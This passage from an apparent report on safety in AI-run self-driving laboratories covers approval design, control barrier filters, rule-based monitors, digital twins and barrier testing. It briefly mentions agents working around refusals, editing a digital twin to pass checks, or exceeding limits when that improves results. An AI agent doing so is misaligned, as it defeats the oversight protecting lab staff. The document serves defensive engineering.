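Automatic discovery conflicts with the security practice of default deny, because it tends to make new equipment available as soon as someone plugs it in. A new pump could be in use before anyone has set its limits. An agent looking for a free furnace might find one next door that it isn't meant to use. And if many laboratories use the same driver, one fault in it affects them all.

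The two sides conflict most when finding a device also gives an agent permission to use it. Du and colleagues separate discovery from permission, and point out that a shared catalogue does not by itself establish who may use the devices it lists. Booz Allen's test showed that hiding equipment gives little protection.

A laboratory could let the gateway discover every device but show each agent only the ones in its campaign. New devices would stay read-only until a person had set their limits. This might add an hour to the installation, but a standard driver can save weeks.

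Restricting an agent to specific equipment rules out some useful improvisation. If a heater fails overnight, an agent allowed to use only that heater cannot move the job to another. The laboratory can list acceptable substitutes in advance, with limits for each, but it will sometimes lose a night's work because nobody thought of the right one. That loss is acceptable for equipment that can injure people, such as furnaces and gas lines.

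### When is human approval a real check?

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common ways to involve a person. The agent can ask before every important action, a person can review the result afterwards, or the agent can work alone until a warning sign makes it stop and ask. Reviewing afterwards suits data analysis but is too late to prevent a fire. Stopping at warning signs saves people's time, but if the sign is the agent's own lack of confidence, the laboratory still relies on the agent's judgment. A fixed rule in the gateway, such as requiring approval for any new solvent, is better.

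The systems described above ask for approval at very different points.

| System | When a person approves | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Before the campaign | All injections within the limits |
| Duke | Before sensitive operations | One exact call, sometimes with a set number of repeats |
| Osprey at the Advanced Light Source | Before steps that control the machine | The steps shown to the operator |
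| Penkov's coating machine | When staff issue the agent's access key | Every command at that permission level |
| PUDA and BAIT | Depends on the agent software | Depends on the agent software |
| MHS | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated |

PUDA and BAIT leave approval to the software that runs the agent. One argument for this is that the operator is already looking at that software and would otherwise face different prompts from every instrument. But Du and colleagues warn that if the agent software does not request approval, BAIT will move the hardware without review. A laboratory that combines parts from several suppliers could easily end up with no approval step because each supplier expected another to provide one. The operator can still give approval in the agent's software, but the gateway should verify it before acting.

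Operators who are asked for approval too often get into the habit of granting it without careful reading. At ten seconds each, approving every hardware operation in one AutoDNA cycle would take almost 32 hours, and nobody would still be reading the requests carefully by the end. Operators may also turn the requests off. Osprey lets them change the approval settings during a session with a short typed instruction. This is useful in a control room, but the software should log each change and restore the stricter setting when the session ends.

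Approval is a check when the person understands the hazard, has time to think and can easily refuse. The request also has to show the right information. Toronto's card was adequate for measuring tiny samples. A card for a furnace should also show the vessel, its contents, the highest temperature the vessel can withstand and what happens if the cooling fails. Software can handle full queues and duplicate requests so the person can concentrate on the chemistry.

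It also matters who drafts the limits. In Toronto, the agent drafted its own for the researcher to approve. This saves time, but a researcher can easily accept a plausible number on a finished form without checking it. For a hazardous experiment, the chemist should enter the maximum temperature before seeing the agent's suggestion.

Approvals should not last indefinitely. Du and colleagues recommend tying each one to a particular piece of equipment, a particular change and the conditions under which it is valid. An agent that remembers someone approving 110 °C last week should need a new approval today, because the vessel may contain a different solvent.

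Raising a limit deserves more scrutiny than working within it. In Toronto, the researcher who wanted more measurements also raised the injection limit, which was harmless for a few extra samples. If one person both wants a higher yield and controls the furnace's temperature limit, the laboratory should require a second person to approve any increase.

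## Can software keep an agent's commands within physical limits?

If a reactor must never pass 150 °C, software has to keep it below that limit while an agent changes the heating from minute to minute. A command gateway compares the requested value with a limit before the equipment acts, but the value's effect on the reactor depends on how hot the reactor already is, how quickly it loses heat and what is reacting inside. Software can predict this effect from a model and sensor readings, then change or refuse a command that would take the reactor past the limit.

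### Limits as mathematics

*Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026 by researchers in China, sets out the theory in the most detail. It represents the laboratory's *state* as a list of numbers for temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks of material and progress through the procedure. It expresses each operating limit as a formula for the remaining margin. For a reactor at temperature x with a limit of 150 °C, the margin is h = 150 − x. The laboratory is within its limits when every margin is zero or more.

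A reactor at 149 °C that is heating by 20 °C a minute is within its limit but about to break it. A *control barrier function* is a margin that software can protect by restricting how fast it shrinks. The usual rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant. The margin can shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero, so a reactor that starts below its limit cannot exceed it. Control engineers had proved this before *Safe-SDL* applied it to laboratories.

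A filter between the agent and the equipment enforces the rule. If the agent's command u_agent obeys the rule, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the permitted command u closest to u_agent, as measured by (u − u_agent)².

*Safe-SDL* argues that changing commands as little as possible preserves the scientific intent. This is probably true of a robot arm that takes a slightly wider path, but a reaction heated more slowly may give a different product. The filter should therefore report every change to the agent and record it with the results.

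### One heater

Suppose a reactor's temperature x, in °C, follows this equation, with time in minutes:

dx/dt = −0.01(x − 20) + u

The room is at 20 °C, and each minute the reactor loses 1% of the difference between its temperature, x, and the room's. The command u is the heating in °C per minute. With a limit of 150 °C and γ = 0.1, the filter requires dx/dt ≤ 0.1(150 − x).

At 140 °C, the filter lets the reactor warm by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 °C a minute. The reactor is losing 0.01 × 120 = 1.2 °C a minute, so the filter allows heating of up to 2.2 °C a minute. If an agent requests u = 5, the filter reduces it to 2.2. Without the filter, the reactor would pass 150 °C in less than three minutes and eventually approach 520 °C.

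The filter would have passed the same request unchanged at 100 °C, and it starts reducing it at about 109 °C. At 150 °C it allows 1.3, which equals the amount the reactor loses, so the reactor approaches 150 °C without crossing it.

Suppose the sensor reads 10 °C low. When the reactor is at 150 °C, the sensor reads 140 °C and the filter still allows heating of 2.2 °C a minute. The reactor loses only 1.3 °C a minute, so it warms by 0.9 °C a minute and passes its limit. It settles near 159 °C, while the sensor shows 149 °C.

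The filter has no bug in this example. The proof concerns the reactor's true temperature, but the software has only the sensor's reading, so *Safe-SDL*'s guarantee depends on the sensor. The guarantee also depends on the model. If a reaction releases heat that the model's equation leaves out, the filter will allow too much heating even with a perfect sensor.

The table shows where the reactor ends up if the agent keeps asking for u = 5.

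| Condition | Heating allowed at a true 150 °C | Temperature the reactor approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and model are correct | 1.3 | 150 °C |
| Sensor reads 10 °C low | 2.2 | 159 °C |
| Sensor has slipped out and reads 20 °C | 5, the full request | 520 °C |
| Reaction adds 1 °C a minute | 1.3 | 160 °C |
| Reaction adds 2 °C a minute | 1.3, falling to zero by about 164 °C | 220 °C |

In the last case, the filter turns the heater off, but the reactor keeps getting hotter because the filter cannot cool it. Many reactions also release heat faster as they warm up, so a real reactor could get much hotter than 220 °C.

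### How far can better mathematics help?

Staff can allow for small sensor errors by lowering the filter's limit. If they know that the sensor never reads more than 10 °C low, they can set the limit to 140 °C, and the reactor will settle at no more than 149 °C. But this also prevents a reactor with an accurate sensor from going above 140 °C.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) develops a general version of this idea and tests it on a Segway that estimates its position with a camera. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a similar method keeps its guarantee when errors are small. Stronger settings tolerate more error, but settings that are too strong make the commands swing sharply in response to tiny changes. Neither method would help much if a sensor had fallen out of the reactor, but an independent cut-out with its own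 sensor would still act.

Errors in the model are harder to bound, because a chemist may not know how much heat a new reaction will release. The model can also be wrong about a familiar reaction. *Oscillatory thermal instability and the Bhopal disaster* (2010) analyses the reaction between water and methyl isocyanate, the toxic liquid involved in the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. With surroundings at 292 K (19 °C), a standard heat-balance diagram predicts no runaway, but an analysis of how the temperature changes over time predicts a catastrophic one.

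Delays cause another problem. In the example, cutting the heating slows the temperature rise immediately, but if the heater warms the reactor through an oil bath, the reactor will keep warming for a while after the power is cut. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) shows that a basic barrier function can't enforce a limit on a quantity that the command doesn't affect directly. More advanced versions can, but they would also need an accurate model of the oil bath.

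The filter also has to keep running. If it stopped responding with the reactor at 140 °C and the heating at 2.2, the reactor would pass 150 °C after about ten and a half minutes. *Safe-SDL* recommends running the filter on dedicated hardware with verified firmware. A simple timer that turns the heater off when the filter stops responding would also help.

Many laboratories don't need a barrier function for their heaters. If the agent only sets a target temperature and the hotplate's own controller manages the power, a fixed cap on the target provides most of the same protection and can fail in fewer ways. A barrier function is more useful when the agent directly controls power, flow or movement.

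### Simulating a command before carrying it out

A barrier function assumes continuous measurement and control, but agents usually send separate commands such as "add the catalyst". For these, *Safe-SDL* proposes a transaction protocol called CRUTD, modelled on the way databases handle changes:

1. **Create:** the agent submits a request, and the system logs it with the agent's reasoning.
2. **Read:** the system locks the equipment so that nobody else can use it, and takes readings from the sensors.
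3. **Undergo:** a simulation runs the whole operation, including the steps between the start and the target.
4. **Test:** software compares the simulated results with every limit.
5. **Do:** the equipment carries out the command, and the system aborts if the readings stray too far from the prediction.

The system then confirms that the result matches the target and releases the equipment. If any stage fails, it aborts, logs the failure and rolls back where appropriate. Unlike a database, a laboratory cannot undo some steps, such as mixing two liquids, so the simulation and test stages have to catch the most dangerous errors.

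*Safe-SDL* illustrates the protocol with an agent that issues a command to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes.

### What has *Safe-SDL* demonstrated?

*Safe-SDL* calls the catalyst case a documented intervention but does not name the reaction, site or date. It defines useful measures, such as the share of safe operations that the system wrongly blocks, but gives no results for them. The paper is labelled Version 1.0 and leaves empirical deployment results to later versions. It offers a sensible design and a proof that holds under stated assumptions, but does not show a measured reduction in accidents.

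*Safe-SDL*'s main example of a working system is *UniLabOS* (2025), software that has run equipment in four real settings, including a liquid-handling workstation and an organic synthesis station. Both have a protocol called CRUTD, but in UniLabOS the letters stand for Create, Read, Update, Transfer and Delete. UniLabOS's protocol updates the digital record of materials as they physically move, which helps the laboratory know what each vessel contains. UniLabOS can also simulate commands before running them to check for collisions, impossible robot movements and breaches of protocol. However, the four demonstrations did not test *Safe-SDL*'s protocol or its barrier functions.

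Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification, would not close the gap either. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that the verified part is typically a small fraction of a system's code, and that sensor drivers and communications often get only ordinary testing. Verification could therefore miss a failure that begins at the sensor, as in the heater example.

### Rules that check each command

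Rule-based monitors need less mathematics and have done better in tests. RABIT, which Wattoo and colleagues built for the Hein Lab and described in 2024, has 11 general rules and four specific to that laboratory. One general rule keeps a robot arm out of a device whose door is closed. After each command, RABIT also compares the devices' reported state with the expected state and stops the experiment if they differ.

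To test RABIT, a colleague acting as an inexperienced programmer made 16 unsafe changes to scripts for a test bench with cheap robot arms and mock equipment. RABIT caught eight of them at first, 12 after the developers improved it, and 13 (81%) after they added a simulator. It gave no false alarms. The later scores probably overstate its performance, since the developers had already seen the bugs, and they warn against treating 81% as a detection rate for real laboratories.

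RABIT caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment but only one of the three that would have wasted chemicals. Several misses came from poor sensing. The gripper had no pressure sensor, so when an arm failed to pick up a vial, the experiment carried on without one. Two arms from different makers collided because RABIT could not place them accurately on a shared map, with an average error of 3 cm. The developers solved this by letting only one arm move at a time or by putting a virtual wall between them. These fixes are slower or more restrictive, but they do not require a precise shared map.

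Stopping, like cutting the power, is not always safe. Wattoo and colleagues point out that somebody could bump into an arm that has stopped while holding a vial of a volatile substance, so the arm may need to put the vial down first.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to turn laboratories' existing written safety rules into automatic checks. In simulation, the model's checks caught 41 of 70 unsafe scenarios, compared with 54 for checks that people had translated correctly from the rules. Even the correct translations missed the other 16 because those scenarios needed kinds of monitoring that LabGuard did not have, such as tracking the heat from a reaction.

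LabGuard did better with movement. In a simulated pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, a filter on position and speed alone cut violations from 2.8 to 0.9 per run, and the complete system cut them to 0.6.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a software model of a laboratory, kept up to date with sensor readings and command records. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a digital twin that Google built for a pipetting robot. VERID tracks the position of every plate and the liquid in every well. Before the robot runs a block of commands, VERID runs them on a copy of the current state. It checks them again against the live state just before sending them to the robot.

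In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so VERID rejected the move. The agent switched to mixing with seven tips, which fitted.

This avoided the collision but caused an error that VERID did not model. Mixing left concentrated dye on the inside of the seven tips, and each tip later carried about 4.9 microlitres of extra dye into its well. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so it appeared to deliver too little. The agent found the cause by repeating the mixing with a different tip left dry. The extra dye was harmless, but the same error with a reactive chemical might not be.

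Delley and colleagues say that VERID also rejects hazardous combinations of chemicals, but all three of its case studies used only dyes and water, so they could not test this. There is good evidence that VERID catches impossible movements and tracks liquids, though the team does not report how many errors the simulation missed overall.

Simulations of physical handling can also be wrong about whether a run is safe, as SafeLab's were for some runs. A laboratory should check its own simulator against real runs with harmless materials before relying on it for hazardous ones.

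The agent must also be unable to edit the twin's record. If it could change a vessel's recorded contents from solvent to water, a dangerous command could pass every check.

### Cameras that watch the room

Command checks do not detect a person lying on the floor or a fire on a neighbouring bench. Chemist Eye, developed at the University of Liverpool, uses cameras and a model that interprets images to look for people without lab coats and people who may have collapsed. Infrared cameras raise a fire alert when a chosen spot passes a set temperature (55 °C in the tests). The system then uses the model to choose where to move the mobile robots, and alerts staff.

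The April 2026 version of *Chemist Eye* reports scores of 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for decisions. The tests used recordings from a real laboratory but simulated the robots' responses.

The 95% is weaker evidence of the model's judgment than it seems. The 2025 preprint *Chemist Eye* breaks down the results for two models. When the models had to choose from every valid position during a simulated fire, they succeeded in 11 of 40 trials. When ordinary software had first removed the positions near people and hazards, they succeeded in 36 of 40. The fixed rules therefore accounted for most of the success. The developers conclude that such models are "not yet trustworthy for making autonomous safety-related decisions" but show promise for alerting people.

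A written procedure can help a camera system identify what to look for. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception for Laboratory Safety*, tested this on videos of molecular biology work and reduced the missing rate from 65% to 33.75%, which is still far too high for a laboratory to rely on cameras alone. A camera system is best used as an extra alarm, in a laboratory set up so that a missed alarm alone should never cause an injury.

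### Which hazards suit software checks?

Software works best when a sensor can measure the dangerous quantity directly and people know the limit in advance.

| Hazard | Useful check | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot collisions | Compare the planned path with a map of the bench | Moved equipment, or an object in the gripper that the map leaves out |
| Overheating by a heater | Limit the target temperature or the heating rate | A loose sensor, delays or reaction heat |
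| Overfilling | Keep a running total for each vessel | Leaks, pipetting errors or a wrong starting volume |
| Unknown chemistry | Permit only reactions that a chemist has approved | An approved reaction that behaves unexpectedly at a larger scale |
| Mislabelled reagents | Identify the contents with a second, independent method | A contaminant that neither method detects |
| Harm that builds up over many steps | Track a total across experiments | A total that nobody thought to track |

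Checks for the first three hazards are well worth having, and they can run on every command without tiring anyone. Controlling the other hazards depends much more on people and physical barriers.

Unknown chemistry is difficult to write rules for because a rule can cover only dangers that somebody has described. LabGuard checks pairs of substances against a table of known incompatibilities, so it permits any pair the table doesn't list. A stricter system would allow only approved pairs, but that would block much of the exploration that self-driving laboratories are built to do. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent try unfamiliar mixtures only in tiny amounts, behind a shield and with the ventilation running.

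A mislabelled reagent can pass every software check, because the checks apply to the recorded name, not the contents of the bottle. Instruments can also fail to detect the wrong material. *Safe-SDL* describes a case where an automated synthesis made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended product. Mass spectrometry could not distinguish the two, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. The laboratory fixed this by adding a second type of measurement. This takes time and money, so it makes most sense before a step that could be dangerous with the wrong material.

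Harm can also build up through steps that are each within the limits. An agent might send a little acid to a waste bottle on Monday and a little bleach on Thursday, in separate campaigns. Each transfer is permitted, but together they can release chlorine. Software could catch this if it treated the waste bottle as a vessel and tracked its contents from one campaign to the next. People would have to think of tracking the bottle beforehand, and record anything they added to it themselves.

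## How can a laboratory tell whether its barriers work, and who is responsible?

Like a furnace cut-out, the other barriers can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a firewall with a leftover rule that allows traffic it should block still carries the agent's ordinary requests as usual.

A laboratory can easily leave its barriers untested. Liu and colleagues report that neither the emergency stop nor a separate Stop control was tested in the Toronto campaign. If they hadn't said so, readers would probably assume the emergency stop worked. They also haven't tried a run in which an undesirable result pauses the work until a person decides whether to continue. A careless test can mislead too, because software may acknowledge a stop well before the equipment has shut down, as happened on Penkov's coating machine.

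### Pressing the stop during a run

Staff should press the emergency stop in the middle of a real run with harmless materials. If a robot arm is carrying a vial of water, they can time how long the arm takes to stop and see whether the gripper keeps hold of the vial. On a furnace, they should measure the current to the heating elements instead of trusting the screen. The emergency stop should leave the fume hood and any cooling on.

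They then need to release the button. The EU's Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026, consolidated text) sets a good standard: releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. The stop must also halt connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, so the arm's button may have to stop the liquid handler too. Staff should also check whether the agent resubmits the interrupted job as soon as the equipment is ready. The gateway should hold the queue until a person clears it.

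*Robotics Safety*, the Grainger College of Engineering's guidance for University of Illinois researchers, calls for regular inspection of emergency stops, sensors and wiring but sets no interval. Testing the emergency stop once a month seems reasonable for equipment that runs unattended. Twelve successful presses a year are weak evidence of reliability, since they rule out only a failure rate above about 22% per press with 95% confidence. But monthly testing means that a broken stop goes undetected for a month at most.

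### What a proof test covers

A *proof test* is a periodic test that looks for hidden faults in a safety device. The cut-out in the earlier example developed hidden faults at a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, and with a yearly test its average probability of failure was 0.0088. That figure assumed the test finds every fault. Some cut-outs have a test button that trips the relay without heating the sensor. Suppose the button finds 60% of faults, and the other 40% stay hidden for the device's ten-year life, or 87,600 hours. The average probability of failure is then:

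0.6 × (2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2) + 0.4 × (2×10⁻⁶ × 87,600 / 2) ≈ 0.040

| Test | Once a year | Once a month |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the sensor past the limit and confirm that the power cuts | 0.0088 | 0.0007 |
| Press the test button only | 0.040 | 0.035 |

Pressing the test button every month instead of every year barely helps, because the button test can't detect a loose or broken sensor. At least once a year, staff should heat the sensor past the limit with the furnace empty. They can lower the limit for this test, but a second person should then check that it is back at its original setting.

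Other devices need their own tests. Staff can test a robot cell's door by opening it while the arm moves slowly, and a gas detector by exposing it to a small amount of test gas. A specialist should test or replace relief valves at the interval the maker recommends. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to design machines so that users can test the safety functions, where applicable, and to supply any special equipment needed for the tests. A laboratory should ask for the test procedure before it buys a machine.

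### Testing the network from the agent's side

The divided network described earlier permitted 18 of 380 possible connections. To check it, network staff can record every connection the devices open during at least one full campaign, then compare the record with the list of permitted connections. A recorded connection that isn't on the list is either a leak or a needed connection that nobody listed. A permitted connection that never appears in the record may be unnecessary, or the recording may have missed part of the network.

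Recorded traffic can't reveal an open route that nobody has used yet, so staff should also try to connect to the gateway and the other 18 devices from the agent's own server, using the agent's account. Only the connection to the gateway should succeed. The equipment should be idle and safe during this test, because unexpected traffic can crash an old controller. Neither the traffic records nor the connection test would reliably reveal a modem inside an instrument, so somebody also has to walk along the benches with the network diagram. Doing all of this every three months, and after any change to the network, is probably enough for a small laboratory.

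Staff need to test the gateway with requests it should refuse, such as an excessive temperature, an unapproved method or an expired approval. They can do this with the heater's power disconnected, so that a failed check does no harm. They should also send the same requests directly to the last service before the instrument, in case it relies on an earlier service's checks.

The Toronto team got one such test by chance. After the campaign, the agent resubmitted a sample while the instrument was running directly from the vendor's software, and the device service refused the request.

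### Reading the logs while the agent works

That refusal came after Liu and colleagues had exported the log, so their count of 12 doesn't include it. An export was enough for a paper, but a laboratory that reads its logs only after a campaign will be too late to intervene.

Some events should alert a person immediately, including a changed operating limit, an unlisted connection and a tripped safety device. The gateway could also suspend the agent automatically after, say, three refused furnace requests in an hour. Staff should test the alerts by triggering one unannounced at night and timing the response. If someone takes 40 minutes to act, the furnace must be able to stay safe unattended for at least that long.

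The Toronto system attributes actions to the researcher who owns the project room and keeps a separate trace of the agent's tool calls. A laboratory needs both records, because with only the first, an investigator might find a researcher's name beside a command that the researcher never sent.

### Changes that call for a new test

A laboratory that changes every week cannot rely only on scheduled tests of its barriers. After some changes, the agent should lose access to the affected equipment until staff have repeated the relevant tests.

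| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New instrument or rearranged bench | Network connections, operating limits, the robot's map, emergency stop |
| New model or model version | Gateway refusals, and what the agent does after a refusal |
| Vendor visit or firmware update | Accounts, passwords, remote access, safety limits |
| New chemistry or larger scale | Relief valve size, ventilation, approved limits |
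| Unexplained stop or factory reset | Safety settings against a stored copy, passwords, logs |

A new model is the easiest of these to miss, because a provider may update it without anything changing in the room. The laboratory should keep the model on one version where the provider allows it.

A laboratory could quickly test a new version with replays like those Liu and colleagues ran, in which a simulator returned stored measurements while the agent's tools and the submission checks ran unchanged. The agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign of 8 to 24 injections. The laboratory could add situations where exceeding a limit would seem to improve the result, such as a yield that keeps rising with temperature. A failure would be a good reason to keep the old version, though the test could easily miss rare errors. Liu and colleagues evaluated only Claude Opus 5, so their results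 don't carry over to other models.

### Who answers for what?

Guidance published in December 2025 by the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) advises owners to agree on roles with the AI maker, the equipment supplier and any integrator. Under Grainger College of Engineering's guidance on robots, the principal investigator, who leads the research group, is typically responsible for training. Integrators assess the risks of the design, while users describe the surroundings and keep the assessment up to date. Neither document divides the work for a laboratory run by an agent, but the following split seems sensible.

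| Party | Should answer for | Needs to be told |
|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | Permitted experiments, operating limits, training, unattended runs | Changes to the network and instruments |
| Safety office | Hazard reviews, the schedule of proof tests, stopping unsafe work | That an agent now controls the equipment |
| Network staff | Zones, remote access, traffic checks | Which devices can injure someone |
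| Instrument vendor | Safe design, a full list of accounts, test procedures | That software will send the commands |
| Model provider | Testing the model, notice of new versions and known failures | What kind of equipment the model controls |
| Cloud-laboratory operator | Safety on site, checks on every request | What is in each customer's samples |
| Cloud-laboratory customer | An honest description of materials, control of its own agent | Which hazards the operator does not check |

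The model provider can't reasonably be held responsible for a furnace's temperature, because it doesn't know what is in the vessel. But it may be the only party that knows a new version of the model is more likely to work around refusals, so the contract should require it to tell the laboratory. The law varies by country, but employers generally keep the main duty to protect their staff, whatever software they buy.

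A cloud-laboratory operator should treat every customer's agent as untrusted, even if the customer has tested it carefully. The operator also depends on the customer's honesty, because checking the contents of every tube would be slow and expensive.

The principal investigator should be responsible because they usually understand the chemistry best and can cancel a night's run, though this may be a lot to ask of someone who knows little about networks. The safety office should be able to veto the run, and network staff should be able to cut off the agent without asking anyone first.

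### The PC between two teams

Gaps in responsibility between the safety office and the network team are most likely to involve the instrument PC. The safety office may inspect the furnace every year without asking who can log in to its PC. Network staff may install an update without knowing that the PC stores a temperature limit, and the update could restart the PC during a run or reset the limit to its default.

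The two teams can also work against each other, for example if a rule that locks accounts after failed logins keeps a researcher from shutting down a reaction. To help prevent this, they should share an equipment list that gives the worst harm each device could cause, where each of its safety limits is located and who can change that limit. Both teams should attend at least one emergency-stop test a year, because each will notice things the other misses.

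### US rules and their thresholds

The laboratory standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers hazardous chemicals in containers that one person can handle easily and safely. Employers must write a chemical hygiene plan, review it every year and name an officer to help carry it out. The plan must list activities that need the employer's prior approval, and a university could include reactions chosen by an AI agent in that list. The standard has no specific requirements for AI agents or network access.

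Federal OSHA does not cover employees of state and local governments, including those at public universities, but states that run their own approved programmes do. Students who are not employees are generally not covered either.

OSHA's process safety rule would suit a self-driving laboratory better. It requires a hazard analysis, equipment inspections, a written procedure for managing changes, and a safety review before significantly modified equipment restarts. But it applies only above certain quantities, such as 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) of flammable liquid or 1,500 pounds (680 kg) of chlorine. A laboratory with 200 litres of acetone has about 160 kg, less than 4% of the threshold for flammable liquid.

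The Environmental Protection Agency's risk management rule has a threshold of 2,500 pounds for chlorine. Chemicals used in a laboratory under a technically qualified person's supervision generally don't count toward the rule's thresholds.

These thresholds make sense for preventing disasters that harm people outside the site, but one litre of burning solvent can kill someone standing next to it. A laboratory below the thresholds can still adopt the procedure for managing changes, which requires little more than a form and a second signature.

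### Standards for instruments and robots

IEC 61010 covers the safety of electrical equipment for measurement, control and laboratory use, with separate parts for heating equipment and automated laboratory equipment. It requires equipment to stay safe after a single fault, such as a failed component. The standard is useful when buying a furnace, but it applies to the furnace as sold, not to the combination of furnace, robot and agent that the laboratory then builds.

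ISO 10218:2025 comes closer to covering the combination. Its first part deals with the industrial robot, and its second deals with the complete robot cell, including the gripper and nearby machines. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements where cybersecurity affects safety. ISO wrote the standard for industry, so a university may have to use it as guidance for a small bench-top arm.

Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Neither can show that an agent's next experiment is safe.

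### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers, makers will have no transition period in which they can choose between the old and new rules. Suppliers can keep selling products that were already on the market under the old directive.

The rules on tampering fit AI agents well. Connecting another device, even a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation, and an agent's server is presumably such a device. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against both accidental and intentional corruption, so the rule covers corruption that an agent causes by mistake. The machine must also record changes to its software and configuration, which would help a laboratory investigate an altered limit.

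The maker sets the limits for safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space.

An outside body has to assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. If the learning system is built into a machine, the assessment covers only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A camera that keeps learning and stops a robot when someone approaches would probably need this assessment.

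An agent that chooses experiments probably would not count as a safety component under EU law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI rules in July, states that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. Automation and performance optimisation don't count. An agent that raises yields could therefore direct a robot arm without being a safety component.

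The amendment also moved most AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains, makers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under that Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

According to EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency, the regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. A rig for one project may qualify, but a robot cell that a laboratory uses for five years is hard to call temporary. A furnace with no moving parts does not count as machinery under the regulation, and other product rules apply to it. A laboratory that links several machines into one system for its own use may also take on a manufacturer's duties, so it should get advice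 before building the system.

Machine makers are still waiting for some of the guidance. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that an expert group endorsed the chapter on tampering on 5 November 2026. It adds that the editors had not yet agreed the text on AI safety functions, and that the supporting standard on tampering, EN 50742, was still a final draft.

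Industry groups had asked to postpone the tampering rules until 11 December 2027, when most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that these groups estimated compliance would cost more than €1 million per platform architecture. Trade unions opposed an earlier version of the request, arguing that the dangers of remote access were not new and that makers who had done nothing so far would not use the extra time. The July amendment left the January date unchanged. A laboratory buying a robot in early 2027 should ask how the robot meets the tampering rules and should expect some of the answers to be vague.

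### A plan for one small laboratory

Suppose a group of six people wants an agent to run a liquid handler that mixes solutions, a robot arm that carries crucibles, and a furnace that heats them overnight. The estimates below are rough and assume that the university provides an electrician and some network support.

| Order | Barrier | Effort in person-days | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
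| 1 | Furnace cut-out with its own sensor and a hand-set limit | 1 | A sample that is dangerous below the limit |
| 2 | Guard, door interlock and emergency stop for the arm | 3 | Someone bypasses the interlock; a hot crucible falls |
| 3 | Small bottles, a spill tray and no incompatible chemicals on the liquid handler | 1 | A mislabelled bottle |
| 4 | Network zones and a separate login for each device | 4 | A new cable, or a takeover of the gateway |
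| 5 | Command gateway with fixed limits | 15 | A permitted request that is still a bad idea |
| 6 | First full test of every barrier | 2 | Faults that develop afterwards |

The total is 26 person-days. The three physical barriers take five of these, and they work whatever the agent sends. A group that can spare only one week should install them and have people run the experiments the agent suggests. The gateway takes more than half the total, though adapting an existing one could cut this considerably.

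After the first full test, the agent should gain access in stages. It can start with coloured water in the liquid handler, then use the arm to move empty crucibles at low speed, then run the furnace during the day, and finally run it overnight. Routine work, including monthly stop tests and quarterly network checks, might take half a day a month.

If the furnace overheats once every two years and staff test the whole cut-out yearly, there is about a 4% chance over ten years that the cut-out will fail to stop at least one overheating. Testing it every three months reduces this to about 1%. If staff press the test button once a year but never test the whole cut-out, the chance is about 8%, mostly because of faults that the button cannot find. These numbers depend on the assumed fault rate, but they are a good reason to spend an extra hour on the full test.

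The cut-out doesn't protect against a sample that gives off toxic gas at 300 °C if the furnace's limit is 900 °C. The furnace also needs an extraction duct and a hard-wired airflow switch that cuts the heating if the fan fails, which might add another day of work. A chemist should also approve each new type of sample before the agent can heat it. If nobody knows what a sample will release, the group should heat only a tiny amount, during the day, with someone nearby who can press the stop.
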